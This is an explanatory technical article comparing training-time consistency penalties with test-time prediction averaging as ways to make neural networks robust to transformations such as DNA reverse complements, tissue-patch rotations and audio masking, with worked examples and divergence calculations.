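# Training-time consistency regularisation and test-time averaging for robustness to input transformations

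## Why predictions change when the input is transformed

Neural networks that classify images, DNA or text often change their predictions when the input changes in a way that should make no difference. For example, a tissue sample has no correct orientation, but rotating its photograph by 90 degrees can change the tissue type that a network predicts. Two general remedies work without changing the network's design. Consistency regularisation adds a training penalty that grows with the disagreement between predictions for two versions of the same input. Test-time averaging runs the trained network on several versions of the input and averages the results, without changing the training.

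DNA is the simplest example. The molecule has two strands, and either one determines the other because A always pairs with T and C with G. Biologists read the strands in opposite directions, so where one strand reads AACG, the other reads CGTT, which is called the reverse complement of AACG. Suppose a network estimates whether a sequence contains a promoter, a region where a cell starts copying a gene. For one sequence it outputs (0.9, 0.1), meaning a probability of 0.9 for "promoter" and 0.1 for "no promoter", but for the reverse complement it outputs (0.4, 0.6). The predicted class changes even though both sequences describe the same piece of DNA, so one of the predictions must be wrong.

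The numbers are only illustrative, but real models do behave this way. *Towards a Better Understanding of Reverse-Complement Equivariance for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2022) reports that standard networks can give very different predictions for the two DNA strands, even when the training set contains both.

### Probabilities, logits and loss

A classifier of this kind first produces one unbounded score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, as the *Softmax Regression* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning shows. If the promoter logit is 2.2 above the other one, softmax gives (0.9, 0.1); if it is 0.4 below, softmax gives (0.4, 0.6). The prediction in the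 example flips because this difference falls by 2.6, from positive to negative.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. If the sequence does contain a promoter, the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 on the original and −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 on the reverse complement. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses, since the loss grows without bound as the probability of the true class approaches zero.

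### Views, orbits and alignment

A label-preserving transformation changes the input but leaves the correct answer unchanged, or changes it in a known way. Taking the reverse complement of a DNA sequence is an example in promoter detection, as is rotating an image in tissue analysis. Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, use square patches of tissue photographs. Four rotations, each with or without a mirror reflection, give eight equally valid versions of each patch.

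Rephrasing a question can change its meaning, so paraphrases need a check that a quarter turn does not. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put paraphrased factual and mathematical questions to 13 language models. Average accuracy usually moved only a little, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong. Because this result depends on the paraphrases keeping the meaning, the team filtered them with a language-model judge and a separate check that each wording implied the other. They reported 92–98% agreement when people reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs.

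Whether a transformation preserves the label also depends on the task. *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models* (Ma, 2025) includes a test in which the network must identify which strand a promoter sequence comes from. Taking the reverse complement of the sequence changes the correct answer to the other strand.

A view is one version of an input, either transformed or original. The orbit of an input is the set of all its views. An orbit normally contains two views for a DNA sequence and eight for a square tissue patch. There is no complete list of paraphrases for a question, so methods that use paraphrases can only sample them.

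A network f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g, so its output is constant across each orbit. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), so its output changes to match the change in the input. A promoter classifier should be invariant. Equivariance matters when the output has its own layout, as in the many genomic networks that predict a profile, for example how often copying starts in each of a row of short bins along the sequence. If the profile for a sequence is (1, 5, 2, 0), an equivariant network gives (0, 2, 5, 1) for the reverse complement, because the same peak is now third from the left.

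Comparing those two profiles bin by bin would show a difference in every bin, though the network has made no error. Averaging them directly would be worse, because the result, (0.5, 3.5, 3.5, 0.5), spreads one sharp peak evenly over two bins. Alignment prevents both problems by mapping the output for a transformed input back to the original frame before any comparison or averaging. Here it reverses the second profile, which then matches the first exactly. When a network predicts a separate profile for each strand, Ma's alignment step swaps the two strand channels as well as reversing the bins. A single class label needs no mapping, so alignment leaves it unchanged. Alignment is usually written as Π.

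### Where the disagreement comes from

Nothing in an ordinary network makes its outputs agree across different views of the same input. Zhou and colleagues describe the consequence for convolutional networks whose filters detect short DNA patterns, or motifs. A motif and its reverse complement are different strings of letters (unless the motif is its own reverse complement, as ACGT is), so learning both is as hard for a standard network as learning two unrelated motifs. If training has produced a good detector for one form and a poor one for the other, the prediction will depend on which strand the user supplied.

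But the output can change without changing the predicted class. Just before its final step, the network has turned the input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The final step divides the space of representations into one region per class. The margin is the distance from a representation to the boundary between its two most likely classes. Chen and colleagues found that a prediction flips when the orbit has points on both sides of that boundary, and that the orbit's spread alone hardly predicts flips. Networks trained on large collections of tissue images scattered the eight views about as widely as general-purpose networks did, but their predictions flipped less often because their margins were larger. A stable prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the symmetry, since the input may just lie far from any boundary.

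### What data augmentation leaves behind

Most practitioners already do something about the problem. Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the inputs, each with the original label. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) described it as by far the commonest way to build in invariance, outside a few standard layer types. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, write its objective as the task loss ℓ averaged over views:

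augmentation loss = mean over the views v of x of ℓ(f(v), y)

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that augmentation changes the data distribution rather than the model. For example, random rotation turns a training set of upright rectangles into one with rectangles at every angle, but the network can still respond differently to each angle.

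Augmentation makes predictions more consistent across views by training every view to fit the same label. Botev and colleagues found that an image classifier's predictions differed much more across views when it was trained without augmentation. But the loss contains no term that compares two views, so a consistent network and an inconsistent one can have the same loss. In the promoter pair, the network gives "promoter" a probability of 0.9 on one strand and 0.4 on the other, so its predicted label changes. Its average loss is (0.11 + 0.92)/2 ≈ 0.51. A network that gives "promoter" a probability of 0.6 on both strands is perfectly consistent, but its average loss, −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, is exactly the same because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6².

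The training updates do not compare the two predictions either. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the label, which is (−0.1, 0.1) for the original sequence and (−0.6, 0.6) for its reverse complement. Neither gradient depends on what the network predicts for the other view. Usually the two predictions are not even computed in the same training step, since practitioners tend to draw a single view of each input per step. The augmentation baseline that Ma uses selects one of a sequence's two strands at random, with equal probability. Ma writes that augmentation "does not enforce agreement".

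A network that predicted the correct label probabilities on every view would automatically agree across views. One of Ma's theorems implies that if the labels are symmetric and the loss is strictly convex, the best possible predictor is consistent without any penalty. The disagreement that remains after augmentation therefore comes from imperfect fitting, which affects every real network to some degree because it has too little data or its training stops short of the optimum.

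When an orbit is large, a training set can include only a sample of it. Both strands of every DNA sequence will fit, for example, but not every rotation of a molecule in three dimensions. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) notes that a symmetry learned from augmented data holds only approximately. For polynomial models, *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman, 2026) proves that the remaining symmetry error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of random rotations, so halving the error takes four times as many rotations.

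The kind of transformation matters too. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer on three-dimensional point clouds. The network learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale from fairly few augmented copies. It needed far more for distortions that alter angles, and even then it remained less accurate and less consistent.

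*Data Augmentation* (2026) proves that, when the class of possible models is expressive enough, augmentation gives exact invariance only if it uses the entire set of transformations. It also proves that a small random subset is enough, on average, for the full statistical benefit of the symmetry. Both results concern classical estimators, not deep networks, but they suggest that a model can gain most of the accuracy a symmetry offers and still give visibly different predictions for different views of the same input.

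### Two remedies and the dispute between them

The consistency penalty puts the missing comparison into the training loss. For DNA it reads:

training loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x), Π f(RC(x)))

RC(x) is the reverse complement of x. D measures disagreement and is zero only when the two predictions are the same; for class probabilities, a common choice is the symmetric KL divergence. The penalty strength λ sets the weight of agreement relative to the task loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. With the penalty, the network that gives 0.6 on both strands scores better than the one that gives 0.9 and 0.4. However, D doesn't depend on the label y, so the penalty is just as low when the predictions agree on a wrong answer as when they agree on the right one.

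Test-time averaging leaves the trained network as it is and changes what the user does with it:

averaged prediction = mean over the views gx of Π f(gx)

Each transformation has its own Π. The mean for the promoter pair is (0.65, 0.35) whichever strand the user starts from, so the final prediction no longer flips between strands. The network itself still gives 0.9 on one strand and 0.4 on the other. Many papers call this averaging test-time augmentation. It differs from test-time adaptation, which changes the network's weights during use.

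A third approach is to build the symmetry into the architecture, for instance by pairing each DNA filter with a second filter that shares its weights and detects the reverse complement of the same motif. Researchers still disagree about whether this works better than learning the symmetry from data, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues point out that the protein-structure model AlphaFold3 no longer has the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold2.

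Researchers disagree most clearly about whether the penalty or averaging gives better accuracy. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) ranked averaging above augmentation, and augmentation above doing neither. In 2022, Botev and colleagues concluded that making the network itself invariant is better than averaging the predictions of a network that is not, although their objectives used averaging during training. In genomics, Zhou and colleagues advise users to start with ordinary augmented training and average afterwards, whereas Ma argues for the penalty.

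Ma also objects that averaging hides the network's inconsistency without removing it. Whether that is a defect when users see only the averaged answer depends on what we can learn about a network from its flip rate, beyond what its accuracy shows. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes under the transformation.

Averaging requires two runs of the network per DNA sequence and eight per tissue patch every time the model is used, while the penalty adds computation only during training. Both methods assume that the transformation preserves the label. Ma's strand test is designed to violate that assumption. It is harder to know how often the assumption partly fails, unnoticed, in tasks where everyone takes the symmetry for granted.

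## The case for training the model to agree

Supporters of the consistency penalty want a network that gives consistent answers in a single run. Ma argues that a DNA model that is sensitive to strand direction is harder to interpret and can distort large-scale scans of the genome. If a researcher scores a million sequences and then looks for the letters that drove the high scores, averaging over both strands fixes the scores, but the researcher has to average again to find the letters, and again in every later tool that calls the network. The penalty is applied only during training, and every later use benefits because its effect is stored in the weights. It also works on large pretrained networks that have no built-in symmetry.

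Running the model only once per input matters most where computing power is scarce. *BranchShine-CR* (Navas, Chevtchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a small network that turns speech in many languages into phonetic symbols, intended for pronunciation practice on a user's own device. During training, the network processes two versions of each recording, each with different stretches of time and bands of frequency blanked out, and a penalty pushes the two outputs together. Once trained, it processes the intact recording once. Averaging over damaged recordings then would make little sense, so training with the penalty can use transformations that don't help test-time averaging. Botev and colleagues similarly warn that very strong image distortions can be useful in training, but averaging over them at test time may not reliably raise accuracy.

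Botev and colleagues also argue that a network's individual predictions should be consistent with one another. They contrast this with trained averaging, which computes the training loss only on the averaged prediction. For the promoter pair, the average gives "promoter" a probability of 0.65 and the loss is −ln 0.65 ≈ 0.43. A network that gives 0.65 on both strands has the same loss, so training does not push the predictions of 0.9 and 0.4 closer together. They illustrate this with a two-weight classifier on a problem with rotational symmetry. When training averages the logits, all the weight settings along a line are equally good, but only one is symmetric. Computing the loss on each view's prediction separately leaves one best setting, which is symmetric. They suspect that in large networks a few confident views dominate the average, so training does little to improve predictions on the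 others.

There is a statistical argument too: a model that must agree across views has less to estimate. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, proved this for linear regression with d input features, N training examples and label noise of variance σ². Let d_aug be the number of independent directions in which the transformation moves the inputs. A model that agrees across views cannot respond to any of those directions, so it has only d − d_aug coefficients left to fit:

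expected excess error with forced agreement = (d − d_aug) σ² / N

expected excess error with augmentation alone = (d − d_aug + d′) σ² / N

The extra term d′ depends on the transformation and lies between 0 and d_aug. With 30 features, 50 examples, σ = 1 and d_aug = 25, forced agreement gives an error of 0.1, while augmentation gives an error between 0.1 and 0.6. Yang and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, and its results matched the formulas.

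For reverse complements, however, d′ is zero. If the training set contains both strands of every sequence, swapping the strands leaves the least-squares loss unchanged, and because the loss has only one solution, the swap must leave that solution unchanged too. Augmentation alone therefore gives the same linear model as forced agreement. Forced agreement has an advantage when the copies cover only part of an orbit, or when the transformation is something like doubling a feature, which was part of the simulation. The theorem therefore supports forced agreement more strongly for random crops and masks than for DNA strands. In deep networks the remaining disagreement comes from imperfect fitting, which the theorem does not cover.

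### One training step

The promoter pair can also illustrate Ma's objective, with "promoter" as the correct label and λ = 0.1. The program computes the reverse complement and runs both versions of the sequence through the same weights. Both can go into one batch. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this too, but applies a similar penalty to two runs on a single unchanged input. The network outputs p = (0.9, 0.1) for the original and q = (0.4, 0.6) for the reverse complement. These predictions need no alignment because the output is a class label. The task loss on the original is 0.11. The symmetric KL divergence between the predictions is 1.30, and multiplying it by λ gives 0.13, so the total loss is 0.24.

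Training then changes the weights to lower this total. The gradient on the promoter logit shows which way each prediction moves:

| Source of the gradient | Original | Reverse complement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task loss | −0.10 | 0 |
| Penalty × 0.1 | +0.07 | −0.11 |
| Total | −0.03 | −0.11 |

A logit moves against its gradient, so both promoter logits rise, and the one for the reverse complement rises about four times as fast. The label term more than offsets the penalty's downward effect on the correct prediction, while the penalty moves the wrong prediction towards the correct one. In a real network both predictions come from the same weights, so they cannot move as independently. Above λ ≈ 0.14, the penalty's effect on the original would outweigh the label's, and the correct prediction would lose confidence.

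### Measuring the disagreement

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average extra loss from predicting q when the labels really follow p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

For the promoter pair, KL(p‖q) is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ 0.551, while KL(q‖p) ≈ 0.751. Because the two directions differ, using one-way KL means choosing which prediction is the reference. The penalty is largest when the other prediction gives a tiny probability to a class that the reference considers likely. Symmetric KL avoids the choice by adding the two directions, which gives 1.301 when the unrounded values are summed.

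The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each prediction with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2 instead:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here m is (0.65, 0.35), the two KL terms are 0.168 and 0.129, and their mean is 0.148. The measures differ much more when two predictions contradict each other with great confidence:

| Measure | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999) |
| --- | --- | --- |
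| KL(p‖q) | 0.551 | 6.89 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.751 | 6.89 |
| Symmetric KL | 1.301 | 13.79 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.148 | 0.685 |

Symmetric KL has no upper limit, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two predictions cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) note this limit when they introduce the Jensen–Shannon penalty in *AugMix*, a method for making image classifiers robust to noise, blur and bad weather. The limit is useful when a transformation changes what an image appears to show. In their example, a bird seems to change species when its colours change. Without a limit on the penalty, a few such images could dominate training. However, the Jensen–Shannon penalty also responds weakly to real contradictions. For the confident pair above, the gradient of symmetric KL with respect to each logit is nearly 300 times that of Jensen–Shannon.

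Controlling symmetric KL also controls Jensen–Shannon. KL is convex in its second argument, which means that its value at a midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two ends. The midpoint m lies between p and q, so

KL(p‖m) ≤ ½ KL(p‖p) + ½ KL(p‖q) = ½ KL(p‖q)

because KL(p‖p) = 0. In the same way KL(q‖m) ≤ ½ KL(q‖p). Averaging the two inequalities gives

JS(p, q) ≤ ¼ [KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)]

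so Jensen–Shannon is at most a quarter of symmetric KL. Ma states a looser bound of one half. For the promoter pair the quarter bound is 0.325 and the true value is 0.148. Even a quarter is generous: a finer argument, which compares the curvature of the two measures as functions of p/q, brings the constant down to one eighth, and small disagreements come arbitrarily close to that.

When the network predicts a number instead of class probabilities, Ma uses the squared error (μ − μ̃)²/2σ², where μ and μ̃ are the two aligned predictions. This equals the one-way KL between two normal distributions with those means and a common standard deviation σ. For predicted expression levels of 3 and 2 with σ = 1, it gives 0.5. Squared error suits counts less well, since it treats a gap between 50 and 49 like a gap between 2 and 1. A symmetric KL for Poisson counts, (a − b) ln(a/b), gives 0.02 for the first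 gap and 0.69 for the second. For counts, Ma allows either this KL or squared error on log-transformed values.

### What symmetric KL charges for a small gap

Symmetric KL has a simple form in terms of logits. Let z be the logits behind p and z + Δ those behind q. For every class, ln qᵢ − ln pᵢ equals Δᵢ plus the same constant, and the constant cancels because both sets of probabilities add up to one. What remains is exact:

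symmetric KL = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) Δᵢ

In the promoter pair the probability changes by 0.5 and the difference between the logits by 2.603, and their product is 1.301.

If Δ is small, the change in the probabilities is approximately F(p)Δ. The matrix F(p) has entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Statisticians call it the Fisher information, and it measures how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits. Substituting it gives

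symmetric KL ≈ Δᵀ F(p) Δ = Σ pᵢΔᵢ² − (Σ pᵢΔᵢ)²

which is the variance of the logit changes when each class counts in proportion to its probability. Adding the same number to every logit costs nothing, as it should, because softmax ignores such shifts. Ma proves the same result and concludes that the penalty gives stable gradients near agreement: they shrink smoothly to zero as the predictions converge.

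With two classes the formula becomes p₁(1 − p₁)δ², where δ is the change in the difference between the logits. The factor p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 for an undecided prediction, 0.09 at 90% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%. The same logit gap therefore adds about 25 times as much to the penalty on an undecided input as on one where the network is 99% sure. This weighting is sensible if the goal is to prevent flips, since undecided inputs are near the boundary. But a network can have a low penalty and still respond quite differently to two views if it is confident about both. The approximation is poor for a gap as large as the promoter pair's. It gives 0.61 starting from p and 1.63 starting from q, and the true value lies in between.

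### Temperature

Ma divides all logits by a temperature T = 2 before computing the penalty, which softens the predictions. The promoter pair becomes (0.75, 0.25) and (0.45, 0.55), and its symmetric KL drops from 1.301 to 0.391. When the two sets of logits are close, the penalty includes a factor of 1/T². *R-Block* (2023), a related method for convolutional networks, multiplies its KL term by T² to compensate. Ma's objective has no such correction, so the same λ gives a weaker penalty at T = 2 than at T = 1.

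A higher temperature also extends the penalty to confident inputs that it would otherwise barely affect. At T = 2, a prediction of 0.99 softens to 0.91, and its factor p₁(1 − p₁) rises from 4% of the maximum to 33%. Only experiments that vary T could show whether this helps, and Ma kept T at 2 throughout.

### Which view carries the label

Ma computes the task loss on the original sequence only, and Hendrycks and colleagues compute it on the clean image only. Liang and colleagues compute it on both runs. Leaving out the distorted copies makes sense for images, because it avoids training the model directly to predict the label from an image that the distortion has ruined. This reason does not apply to DNA, because the label is equally valid for both strands.

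Ma's training objective uses the reverse complement only in the penalty, so setting λ to zero gives ordinary training on one strand, not augmentation. Ma's augmentation baseline attaches the label to whichever strand it draws. The two methods therefore differ in where they use the label as well as in whether they compare predictions, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

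### Moving both predictions or only one

A consistency penalty can pull both predictions together, or it can hold one fixed as a target and move only the other. If p is the fixed target in KL(p‖q), the gradient on q's logits is q − p, which is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with p in place of the label. The result depends on which prediction is the target. In the promoter example, using the original strand as the target raises the reverse complement's prediction towards 0.9, while using the reverse complement lowers the original strand's correct prediction towards 0.4. A fixed target makes sense when there is reason to trust one view more, such as a lightly altered image over a heavily distorted one, but there is no such reason to favour either DNA strand.

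*CR-CTC* (Yao, Kang and colleagues, 2024), a speech recognition method, uses both directions of KL and fixes the target in each. Both predictions still move, each with the other as its label. For the promoter pair, symmetric KL with fixed targets would give gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 on the two promoter logits, compared with 0.73 and −1.12 when gradients also flow through the targets.

Yao and colleagues tested the alternatives on a standard collection of English audiobooks, which has one test set of clear recordings and one of harder ones. The percentages are the share of words that the system got wrong:

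| Training | Clear recordings | Harder recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 2.51% | 6.02% |
| Two-way KL, fixed targets | 2.12% | 4.62% |
| Two-way KL, gradients through the targets | 2.24% | 4.97% |
| Hard labels as targets | 2.14% | 4.84% |
| Targets from a running average of the weights | 2.31% | 5.25% |

They suspect that without fixed targets the network drifts towards a degenerate solution that is insensitive to the masks. A simpler explanation is that some of the extra error may come from too strong a penalty, because near agreement, letting gradients through the targets doubles the penalty's gradient at an unchanged λ. Liang and colleagues let gradients flow through both runs and still report large gains, so fixed targets are not essential.

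### How many views, and what λ means

With more than two views, Botev and colleagues average the KL over all ordered pairs of different views:

penalty = 1/(K² − K) · Σ KL(pₖ‖pₖ′), summed over all k ≠ k′

For eight views of a tissue patch, the sum has 56 terms but requires only eight runs of the network. It leaves out the comparison of each view with itself, which is always zero. Including those zeros in the average would shrink the penalty to (K − 1)/K of its correct value, so the effect of a given λ would change with K. Without them the estimate is unbiased, because every remaining pair consists of two independent draws and has the same expected divergence. At K = 2 the formula gives half the symmetric KL, or 0.651 for the promoter pair.

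Using more views seems to add little to the benefit of the penalty itself. Liang and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, and got 37.25 with two runs per sentence and 37.30 with three. Sadhu (2025), in *Improving Audio Event Recognition with Consistency Regularization*, trained networks to recognise sounds in ten-second clips. On a small training set, mean average precision, a ranking score out of 100, was 36.0 with two views, 35.8 with four and 36.2 with six. On a large training set, three or four views did slightly worse than two. Hendrycks and colleagues found that one clean and two altered images worked better than one of each, and that a further copy brought only a marginal gain. Botev and colleagues report better accuracy with more views, but extra views also reduce random noise in ordinary augmented training,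 which has no penalty.

Published values of λ range from Ma's 0.1–0.5 to the 12 of Hendrycks and colleagues, but much of this difference comes from how the papers define their losses. Liang and colleagues use a weight of 5 for translation, but they halve the symmetric KL and sum the task losses of both runs rather than average them, so their weight is equivalent to 1.25 on the full symmetric KL. The weight of 1 in Botev and colleagues is equivalent to 0.5. Jensen–Shannon over three nearly equal predictions is about one sixth of the average symmetric KL between pairs, so the weight of 12 is equivalent to about 2.

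Botev and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 1 because KL and cross-entropy are both measured in nats, so equal weighting is a natural starting point. Accuracy in their sweeps changed little once λ was large enough, but fell at very large values. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with BLEU at 34.64 without the penalty, 36.05 at a weight of 1, 37.25 at 5 and 36.95 at 10.

### Where the idea came from

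Consistency losses first spread as a way to learn from unlabelled data, since the penalty does not depend on the label. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to a 2014 paper by Bachman and colleagues, and credit Laine and Aila and Sajjadi and colleagues with popularising it in 2016. According to Botev and colleagues, Sajjadi's group minimised the squared distance between the features of transformed copies of an input. In 2017, the Mean Teacher method compared a network's prediction with that of a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the network's own. The averaging makes the targets steadier. FixMatch, in 2020, compared a lightly altered image with a strongly altered one. If the network is confident about the light version, its predicted class becomes the label for the strong version.

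*AugMix* applied the penalty to fully supervised training. It alters each image by applying several random chains of operations, such as rotation and translation, and blending the results with the original. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations that resembled the corruptions in their tests. On small photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, one network's error was 26.9% with standard training, 13.1% with the blended images, and 11.2% when the Jensen–Shannon penalty was added. With a simpler augmentation, the penalty lowered the error from 17.0% to 14.7%. Most of the improvement thus came from the varied images, with the penalty contributing about two percentage points. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) applied the same penalty, still with a weight of 12, to vision transformers, and *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) treats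 it as an option for medical images.

*R-Drop* runs the same sentence through the network twice, leaving the input unchanged. The two predictions differ because dropout switches off random units during training, and Liang and colleagues compare them with symmetric KL. They argue that training uses these thinned networks while the user runs the full one, and that making the thinned networks agree narrows the gap. Across eight translation tasks, the average BLEU score rose from 32.44 to 34.68. Earlier dropout methods compared hidden layers, but Liang and colleagues argue for comparing output probabilities because the task loss acts on them. *Quantum-Inspired Fidelity-based Divergence* (2025) keeps their scheme but replaces KL with a different measure.

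### Speech and sound since 2024

Yao and colleagues combined dropout with two different versions of each recording. Their network outputs a probability for every symbol in each short frame of sound, so the frames of the two versions have to line up. They therefore stretched or compressed each recording before copying it, then masked each copy separately. To keep the comparison fair, they halved the batch size and the number of passes through the data when training with the penalty. The word error still fell by roughly a quarter on the harder recordings.

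Two control experiments suggest that agreement explains only part of the improvement. A masked frame in one copy is often intact in the other, so the penalty also trains the network to fill in missing sound from the context. Leaving the masked frames out of the penalty raised the error on the harder recordings from 4.62% to 5.26%. The penalty also makes the predictions less extreme. A loss that only smooths the predictions, with no second copy, lowered the error from 6.02% to 5.22%, more than half of the full penalty's improvement. The reverse complement of a DNA sequence hides nothing from the network, so training for agreement there does not teach it to fill in missing input.

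The approach has spread quickly in audio. In sound event recognition, Sadhu's penalty raised mean average precision from 37.9 to 39.6 with about 20,000 labelled clips. Also applying it to 1.8 million more clips, without their labels, raised the score to 40.1. For detecting mispronunciations, *Beyond Acoustic Sparsity and Linguistic Bias* (2026) uses symmetric KL between two altered recordings, which is meant to suppress spurious extra sounds in the output.

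Navas and colleagues use the two-way KL with fixed targets and raise its weight over the first 2,000 updates, while the network's predictions are still poor. Their trained network gets 4.47% of phonetic characters wrong, compared with 5.76% for a model with twelve times as many parameters, but the larger model transcribes more utterances perfectly.

They also ran a control that is missing from most of this literature. A consistency penalty needs a second view, which can help even if the two predictions are never compared. In a shorter experiment with two random seeds, the character error was 16.85% with two views and the penalty, 18.90% with two views and no penalty, and 20.72% with a single view. The penalty accounts for 2.05 points of the difference and the second view for 1.82. Comparing the penalty only with single-view training would have attributed all 3.87 points to the penalty.

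## The case for averaging at test time

Adding a consistency penalty requires training the network. Many people who use a large pretrained model cannot do this, because retraining is too expensive or because the owner only lets them send inputs and receive predictions. Test-time averaging needs only those predictions. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock et al., 2021) attributes the method's popularity to its ease of use, since standard software libraries include it and it requires no change to the model and no additional data.

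The decision to average is also easy to reverse. If averaging lowers accuracy on some task, the user can switch it off and use the original network, whereas a network trained with too large a λ has to be retrained. The same weights can serve a pathologist who averages over eight orientations and a user who doesn't average because their images have a fixed top and bottom. The choice can even vary from input to input. Chen and colleagues tested a method that averages only when the network has low confidence in its prediction.

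Averaging differs most clearly from the penalty in that it can be exact. A penalty usually only reduces the disagreement between views, while averaging over the whole orbit removes all of it from the final prediction, on every input, however badly the network has learned the symmetry.

### The averaging operator

Let G be a finite set of transformations that includes leaving the input alone. The averaging operator A turns a predictor f into a new predictor:

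(Af)(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(gx), summed over all g in G

A is also called the Reynolds operator. Af is exactly invariant if G is a group, meaning that applying two members in succession always gives a member of G, and every member has an inverse in G. Leaving a DNA sequence unchanged and taking its reverse complement form a group of two, because taking the reverse complement twice restores the sequence. The rotations and reflections of a square patch form a group of eight.

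To prove the invariance, apply Af to an input that some member h has already transformed:

(Af)(hx) = (1/|G|) · Σ f(ghx)

= (1/|G|) · Σ f(g′x) = (Af)(x), where g′ = gh

The second line holds because composing every group member with the same h only reorders the group. No member can appear twice, since undoing h would then make two different members equal. The proof requires no assumptions about f, so the result holds even for a network with random weights.

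When the transformation also rearranges the output, the predictions must be aligned before they are averaged. Suppose a network predicts the profile (1, 5, 2, 0) for a sequence and (0, 2, 4, 2) for its reverse complement. Reversing the second profile gives (2, 4, 2, 0), and the average is (1.5, 4.5, 2, 0). A user who starts from the other strand gets (0, 2, 4.5, 1.5), which is the same profile reversed, so the averaged prediction is exactly equivariant.

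Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) prove in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that the averaged predictor Af is the invariant function closest to f in mean squared distance, provided that the transformations leave the input distribution unchanged. If f is already invariant, averaging does not change it. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues measured no average gain for a network with the eight symmetries built in.

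### When some of the views are missing

Suppose a user averages predictions over only two views of a tissue patch, as supplied and turned by 90 degrees. These two transformations do not form a group, because two 90-degree turns make a 180-degree turn, which is not included. If the network's probabilities for a class are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the average for the upright patch is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. If the patch arrives already turned by 90 degrees, the average is (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35. The two averages fall on opposite sides of 0.5, even though both include the 90-degree view.

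Averaging over a smaller group gives exact invariance to the transformations in that group. Leaving the patch alone, flipping it horizontally, flipping it vertically and flipping it both ways form a group of four. Averaging over these four views removes all dependence on horizontal and vertical flips, but not necessarily on quarter turns.

Many popular sets of views are not groups. Shanmugam and colleagues use a typical set of 30 for photographs, made from two flips, five crop positions and three scales. A crop has no inverse because it discards pixels that no later step can restore. Averaging over crops can make predictions steadier, but the invariance proof does not apply.

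Some orbits, such as all the rotations of a molecule, are too large to cover, so users average over a random sample. Elesedy and Zaidi describe this as a Monte Carlo estimate of the full average. If the predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the orbit, the average of ten random views has a standard error of 0.2/√10 ≈ 0.06, and two such averages typically differ by about 0.09. The predicted class can therefore still flip when an input's full average lies near the decision boundary. Fixing the random seed makes the answer repeatable for the same input, but a transformed copy still gets a different set of views.

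### The loss of the average

Invariance alone is a weak reason to average, since a network that gives every input the same answer is invariant too. The argument that averaging improves predictions starts from the shape of the loss. Like KL, cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, so the loss of the average is at most the average of the losses:

ℓ(mean prediction, y) ≤ mean of ℓ(prediction, y)

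For the promoter pair, the two sides of the inequality are 0.43 and 0.51. The inequality holds for any network and any set of views, whether or not the views form a group.

But it compares the averaged prediction with the average view, which may be much worse than the view the user already has. In the promoter pair, the original strand alone has a loss of 0.11, and averaging roughly quadruples it, to 0.43. For a user who supplied the reverse complement, averaging would lower the loss from 0.92 to 0.43.

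Over many inputs, these gains at least offset the losses if every view is equally likely to be supplied. The expected loss of a single prediction then equals the mean loss across views, and averaging the predictions cannot raise it. Tissue patches come close to meeting this condition, but holiday photographs don't, because cameras are usually held upright. A network trained on holiday photographs will tend to predict worse on rotated copies, so averaging mixes one good prediction with several poor ones.

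The inequality also does not hold for accuracy, because the error rate is not a convex function of the predictions. Suppose the true class is class 1 and the two views give (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). Only the first view is right, and their average, (0.35, 0.65), is wrong, so averaging reduces accuracy from one half to zero. The loss still satisfies the inequality, since it is 1.05 for the averaged prediction and has a mean of 1.41 over the two views.

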